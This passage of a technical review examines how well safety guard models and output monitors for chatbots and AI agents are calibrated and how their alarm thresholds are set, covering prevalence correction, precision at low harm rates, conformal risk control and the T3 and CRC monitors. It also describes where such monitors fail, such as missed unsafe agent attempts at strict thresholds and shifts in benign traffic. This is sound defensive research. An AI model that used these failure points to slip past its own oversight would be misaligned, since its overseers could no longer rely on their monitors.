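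The paper also measures confident errors directly, as the share of all texts that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard had a low ECE and a low rate of these errors, while Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher. This measure favours guards that are rarely confident. Out of 1,000 texts, a guard that is confident about 900 and wrong on 45 of those has a rate of 4.5%. A guard that is confident about only 100 and wrong on 20 of those has a rate of 2%, although its confident verdicts are four times as likely to be wrong.

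It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from scoring the text. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained network predict the verdict word directly, its average F1 on five datasets fell from 86.0 to 79.2. They give no ECE for that version, which was at a disadvantage because the network had been trained to fill in text rather than to write verdicts. One result supports their explanation. When they attached the same safe response to an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one, the share of responses judged unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. But ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which also predict verdict words but use separate instructions for prompts and responses, showed almost no change.

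Hu, who had no guard of his own in the comparison, ranked two of these models in the opposite order. On six datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, WildGuard's average ECE was 9.2 points and Llama Guard 3's was 15.5. WildGuard missed 10.9% of the harmful texts, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the six datasets. A difference of a point or two between guards is therefore weak evidence of which will be better calibrated on other traffic.

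### Training for calibration

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) build UniGuard by adding a small classifier with only two outputs to the smallest Qwen3Guard model. UniGuard uses these outputs instead of verdict words, so no probability can go to other words.

Its training set presents each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. One part of the training, contrastive learning, teaches the network to represent all forms of a case similarly. Another part compares the model's confidence $c$ on one form with $r$, the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other forms. Apart from small tolerance margins, the penalty is

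$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c)^2$$

with a larger weight on overconfidence. If the model is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the other forms, $r$ is 0.7 and the excess confidence is 0.25. The penalty misses one kind of overconfidence, because $c$ is the confidence in whichever label the model chose. If the model is 95% sure of the wrong label on one form and gives the right label 0.95 on the others, $c$ equals $r$ and the penalty is zero. The ordinary classification loss has to correct that error.

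Pham and colleagues tested the model on agent logs and on two sets of texts supplied with the policies for judging them. The table shows the average of the three results.

| Version | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| UniGuard | 68.7 | 7.9 |
| Without the calibration penalty | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Without contrastive learning | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Temperature scaling instead of the penalty | 68.5 | 18.5 |
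| Contextual calibration instead of the penalty | 68.5 | 15.3 |

The calibration penalty accounts for most of the drop in ECE and hardly affects F1. Contrastive learning accounts for most of the gain in F1, and without it the model is a poor classifier but still fairly well calibrated. On ordinary prompts and responses, where the original model's calibration error was already between 2 and 9 points, UniGuard's average ECE was almost the same as the original model's. Like LLaDA-Guard's results, these come from the model's own developers.

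### The "controversial" class

Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers split the training data in two and trained a strict model and a permissive one on each half, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples. They labelled a text "controversial" if the two models trained on the other half gave it different verdicts.

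The ratio of safe to unsafe training examples shifts the model's scores. Doubling the number of safe examples should lower the logit of "unsafe" by about $\log 2$, so a probability of 0.60 would become 0.43. The labels therefore mark texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Policies differ on some of these texts, but others may simply be hard for the model.

An operator who needs a yes/no decision has to assign the middle class to one side. Suppose a message gets 0.40 for "safe", 0.35 for "controversial" and 0.25 for "unsafe":

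| Treatment of "controversial" | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Counts as unsafe (strict mode) | 0.60 |
| Counts as safe (loose mode) | 0.25 |
| Ignored, with the other two rescaled | 0.38 |

The first two figures can both be calibrated, each for its own policy. The third fits neither policy because it discards a meaningful third of the probability. The order of the steps also matters. Adding the probabilities in strict mode gives "unsafe", but if the guard first writes its most probable verdict, it answers "safe", and strict mode leaves that unchanged.

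The best mode depends on how strict a dataset's labels are. The 8B model's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on the Aegis prompts it was 91.4 and 76.0. The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each dataset. Using the same mode for every dataset gives an average of about 86, whichever mode is used, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. An operator needs to know which policy applies to choose the right mode.

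The choice of mode probably also explains why two measurements of Qwen3Guard's calibration differ so much. Lek and colleagues ran the 0.6B version in strict mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset and measured an ECE of 28.8 points, while Pham and colleagues measured 4.5 points for the same model and dataset. Pham and colleagues also reported an F1 of 78.8, which suggests they used loose mode, since Qwen's developers reported 77.6 for loose mode and 66.5 for strict mode. Qwen3Guard may therefore have ranked poorly in the LLaDA-Guard comparison partly because its policy was stricter than the datasets' labels.

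"Controversial" is also different from abstention. If a guard gives "controversial" 0.98, its confidence is high and the operator's policy can settle the case without a moderator, but if it gives "safe" and "unsafe" 0.48 each, its confidence is low and a moderator should look at the message. Low confidence can be a useful signal for review even without a middle class. When Hu sent the half of the texts with the lowest confidence to human review, the six general-purpose models had an average error rate of 15% on the remaining half, compared with 26% on all the texts.

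## Alarm thresholds when almost all traffic is benign

Many tests of guard models use collections in which a large share of the texts are harmful. Real chatbot traffic is mostly harmless, which changes the probability of harm at a given score and the share of alarms that are correct.

### Correcting a score for prevalence

Suppose an engineer calibrates a monitor on data that is half unsafe, and a message scores 0.9. The odds that it is unsafe are 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, if $x$ is the message and $\pi$ is the prevalence of unsafe messages,

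$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(x\mid\text{benign})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right compares how often such a message occurs among unsafe texts and among benign ones, which doesn't depend on how common unsafe texts are. If only the prevalence changes, from $\pi_0$ in the calibration data to $\pi_1$ in deployment, the odds therefore change by the factor

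$$\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If one deployed message in a thousand is unsafe, this factor is 1/999. The odds fall from 9 to 9/999, and the probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.009.

In logits, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this does not change the size of an error in the log-odds. If the original score is 0.9 but should be 0.95, the corrected score is 0.009 but should be 0.019. The absolute error is smaller after the correction, but the corrected score is about half what it should be.

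An engineer can also leave the scores uncorrected and change the threshold instead. If missing a threat costs $50 and a review costs $2, review is worthwhile when the probability of a threat exceeds 4%. That threshold corresponds to a score of 0.977 on the uncorrected scale.

With a softmax over several labels, the engineer multiplies each class's probability by that class's deployment frequency divided by its calibration frequency, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before such an update. If the harms keep their relative frequencies, the correction is equivalent to adding 6.9 to the benign logit. A monitor without a benign label has no benign logit to adjust, so its scores stay the same however rare harm becomes.

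Correcting each harm's probability separately for its prevalence in deployment can produce large errors. Suppose the calibration data are half benign and one-sixth each violence, self-harm and fraud, while in deployment each harm occurs in one message in 3,000. A message gets 0.50 for violence, 0.49 for self-harm and 0.01 for benign. Correcting all the classes together gives violence 0.046. Correcting violence alone, using only its own prevalence, gives 0.0017, which is 27 times too low. The separate correction ignores a change in the non-violent messages: 40% of them contained another harm in the calibration data, but almost none do in deployment. A calibrated benign probability lets the engineer account for this change.

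### When the benign traffic changes

The correction assumes label shift, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) defines as a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class stay the same. The paper's example is a disease that becomes more or less common but keeps the same symptoms.

Benign traffic can change in ways that the prevalence correction doesn't account for. Suppose 18% of unsafe texts and 2% of benign ones in the calibration data score about 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Crime writers then start using the chatbot. Their harmless drafts make up a tenth of the benign traffic, and a fifth of those drafts score about 0.9. The share of benign messages with that score rises from 2% to 3.8%, so the correct probability is 0.0047, about half of what the prevalence correction gives.

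A real classifier's false-alarm rate also varies with the type of benign text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its classifier, HERALD, wrongly flagged no prompts from a coding collection or a set of school maths problems, but flagged 3% to 6% of the general instructions in Alpaca. If a coding assistant became a general chatbot, its false alarms could multiply even if the prevalence of harmful prompts stayed the same.

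Engineers often don't know the deployment prevalence, but they can estimate it from unlabelled traffic using expectation–maximisation. The algorithm starts with an estimate of the prevalence, corrects all the scores for that prevalence, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate converges.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried this on the decision model Jev by resampling test sets to change the class frequencies. Jev has no known training frequencies for these tasks, so they used its average predictions on a development set. The method reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, where the error had been highest before the shift. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced it far more. These shifts were moderate, and the method is probably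 more fragile at a prevalence of one in a thousand, where scores that average 0.002 too high would triple the estimate in a single round.

### A million messages

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted cases. If a million messages include 1,000 unsafe ones, these rates give 850 correct alarms and 89,910 false ones. The precision, or share of alarms that are correct, is 0.9%. With a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the formula is

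$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table keeps the detection rate at 85% and lowers the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 850 | 89,910 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 850 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
| 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 850 | 100 | 89% |

The lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more unsafe messages. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe examples, whereas a strict threshold depends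 on the few safe examples with the highest risk scores.

Precision also varies between harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to show that some categories of harm are much more common than others. With a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision is 30% for a harm found in one message in 2,000, but 4% for a harm found in one message in 20,000.

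### Several labels, each with its own threshold

A monitor with several harm labels gives a harmless message several chances to trigger an alarm. If $f_i$ is the false-alarm rate of label $i$, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds from the hand-worked monitor also limit the share $F$ of benign messages that trigger at least one alarm:

$$\max_i f_i\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min\Bigl(1,\;\sum_i f_i\Bigr)$$

GLiGuard has 14 harm labels. If each has a 1% false alarm rate, between 1% and 14% of benign messages will trigger at least one false alarm, depending on how much the labels' false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the share is 13.1%, or about 131,000 of the 999,000 benign messages.

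Gao gives the same bound for repeated checks within one task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks produce a false alarm in 40.1% of safe tasks. Scoring several labels at each check adds more chances for a false alarm. A conversation of ten messages, each scored for 14 harms, has 140 chances, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per score could still flag 13% of harmless conversations.

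An engineer can divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the labels, so that a total of 1% gives each of the 14 labels about 0.07%. This always keeps the total within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary if the labels tend to flag the same messages. Another option is to take the highest harm score from each benign calibration message and set a single threshold on those maximums. With a calibrated benign label, the monitor can instead raise one alarm when the benign probability is low enough and use the harm labels only to identify the likely harm.

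### T3: learning only what safe use looks like

A monitor can also do without harm labels, by learning what ordinary use looks like and flagging everything else. This is a form of open-set recognition in which all the known inputs are safe. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, present a system of this kind called T3:

1. Three text encoders turn about 40,000 prompts, chosen as examples of safe use, into embeddings. The prompts come from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly.
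2. Around each safe prompt, the software draws a ball just large enough to contain its nearest few safe neighbours. It checks whether a new text falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. It draws a similar ball around the new text, with a radius set by the nearest few other texts in the same test batch. It checks whether any safe prompts fall inside this ball, and how many.
4. These four statistics from each encoder give twelve numbers. A statistical model fitted to the numbers for safe prompts measures how unusual the new text is.

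Ganguly and colleagues report AUROC and a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their figures fit a different definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when T3 flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the reported rate was 4.35%, which corresponds to 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but not to any whole number of the safe ones. The rates on OR-Bench also correspond to whole numbers of harmful prompts but not of safe ones.

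The table uses the definition that fits and shows one of T3's two versions. The last two columns assume a million messages, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Every row has 49,950 false alarms, which is 5% of the 999,000 benign messages.

| Source of harmful texts | AUROC | Harmful texts missed | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 99.4% | 2.0% | 980 | 1.9% |
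| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 95.8% | 17.3% | 827 | 1.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 546 | 1.1% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 124 | 0.2% |

The safe prompts in these tests came from the same mixture as the training data, so the results don't show how T3 treats unusual but harmless requests. Even a harmless tweet looks different from an instruction to a chatbot, so T3 may partly be detecting tweets rather than harm. Its AUROC of over 99% on harmful coding prompts has the same weakness, because those prompts were compared with general safe prompts, not with harmless requests about similar code.

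The OR-Bench test used harmless prompts that look dangerous, but Ganguly and colleagues first trained T3 on 3,500 such prompts from the same collection. Its AUROC of 93.4% shows that T3 can learn to accept unusual requests from examples, not that it accepts unfamiliar ones. In another test, on WildGuardMix, they counted every prompt marked "adversarial" as harmful, even those labeled harmless, so flagging a harmless but oddly worded prompt counted as a success.

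By design, T3 is likely to flag harmless requests that are unlike its safe examples. If 1% of benign messages were unfamiliar and T3 flagged them all, it would raise 9,990 false alarms per million messages, about ten times the number of unsafe messages. Adding examples of each new kind would help, but they have to be clean. When Ganguly and colleagues used "safe" responses that contained a lot of profanity, no method they tested did much better than chance.

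Low prevalence may also weaken T3 directly, because the statistics in step 3 depend on the other texts in the batch. If a batch contains many offensive tweets, each tweet's nearest neighbours are probably other tweets, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts, which makes the tweet look unusual. A lone offensive tweet in ordinary traffic would have mostly benign neighbours and a larger ball, so it might look more typical. The same tweet's score could therefore change with prevalence, and the usual correction would fail. Without the step 3 statistics, the reported rate rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35%. Ganguly and colleagues report no test at a prevalence as low as one in a thousand.

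### CRC Monitor: limiting false alarms

The name "CRC Monitor" comes from the newsletter article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. The original paper is *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026). CRC stands for conformal risk control, a threshold-setting method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

While a chatbot writes, a separate model called a verifier repeatedly scores how safe the output is so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. An alarm at any point in a safe output counts as a false alarm, so the method accounts for repeated checks.

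To choose $\lambda$, an engineer collects $n$ safe outputs and counts how many of them, $k$, would trigger an alarm at each possible threshold. For a false-alarm limit $\epsilon$, the engineer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next output. If that output comes from the same source as the calibration outputs, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten lowest.

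The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration and future outputs doesn't depend on their order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious about the error the loss measures. A false-alarm loss meets both conditions on the loss, since it is 1 when an output causes a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and lowering $\lambda$ can only remove alarms.

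The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one. With 99 safe outputs and a 1% limit, about 37% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Low limits need many safe examples:

| False-alarm limit | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
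|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column uses a formula from Gao and assumes independent examples. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had only 50 calibration cases, too few for its 1% limit. No finite threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

Detection depends on the verifier. According to the newsletter, CRC Monitor with a false-alarm limit of 20% caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task. It caught only 32% of harmful conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data, where Llama Guard was the verifier. A more complex method, e-valuator, caught 54% of them but raised its alarms later, on average after 55% of the conversation, compared with 26% for CRC Monitor. If one output in a thousand were harmful, a 20% false-alarm rate would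 give a precision of only 0.5%, even with 99.5% detection.

The guarantee still holds if only prevalence changes, because the false-alarm rate depends only on safe outputs, but it can fail on new kinds of safe traffic. When Gao set thresholds for a 10% limit, two monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new agent tasks. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao calculated that chance would produce such a high rate less than 0.2% of the time. An overall limit can also hide large differences between groups. A text-based monitor in the same study had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack.

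### Why a limited error rate is not a probability

CRC Monitor uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. Even random scores would meet a 1% false-alarm limit, though they would catch only about 1% of unsafe outputs.

The limit doesn't give the chance that a particular alarm is correct. One flagged message might have a 5% chance of being unsafe and another a 90% chance, but both trigger the same alarm. With calibrated probabilities, corrected for prevalence, moderators could review the second message first and estimate how many alarms are real without checking them all. If 10,840 flagged messages have an average probability of 0.078, about 850 are unsafe.

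Calibrated probabilities also make it easier to adapt to new costs. If a review becomes $1 cheaper in the earlier example, the threshold for review falls from 4% to 2%. A limit on false alarms doesn't tell an operator how far to move the threshold, because it doesn't show how many more unsafe messages a looser one would catch. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed detections instead, but this requires labelled unsafe outputs that resemble future ones. That guarantee can fail when new attacks appear, just as a limit on false alarms can fail when benign traffic changes.
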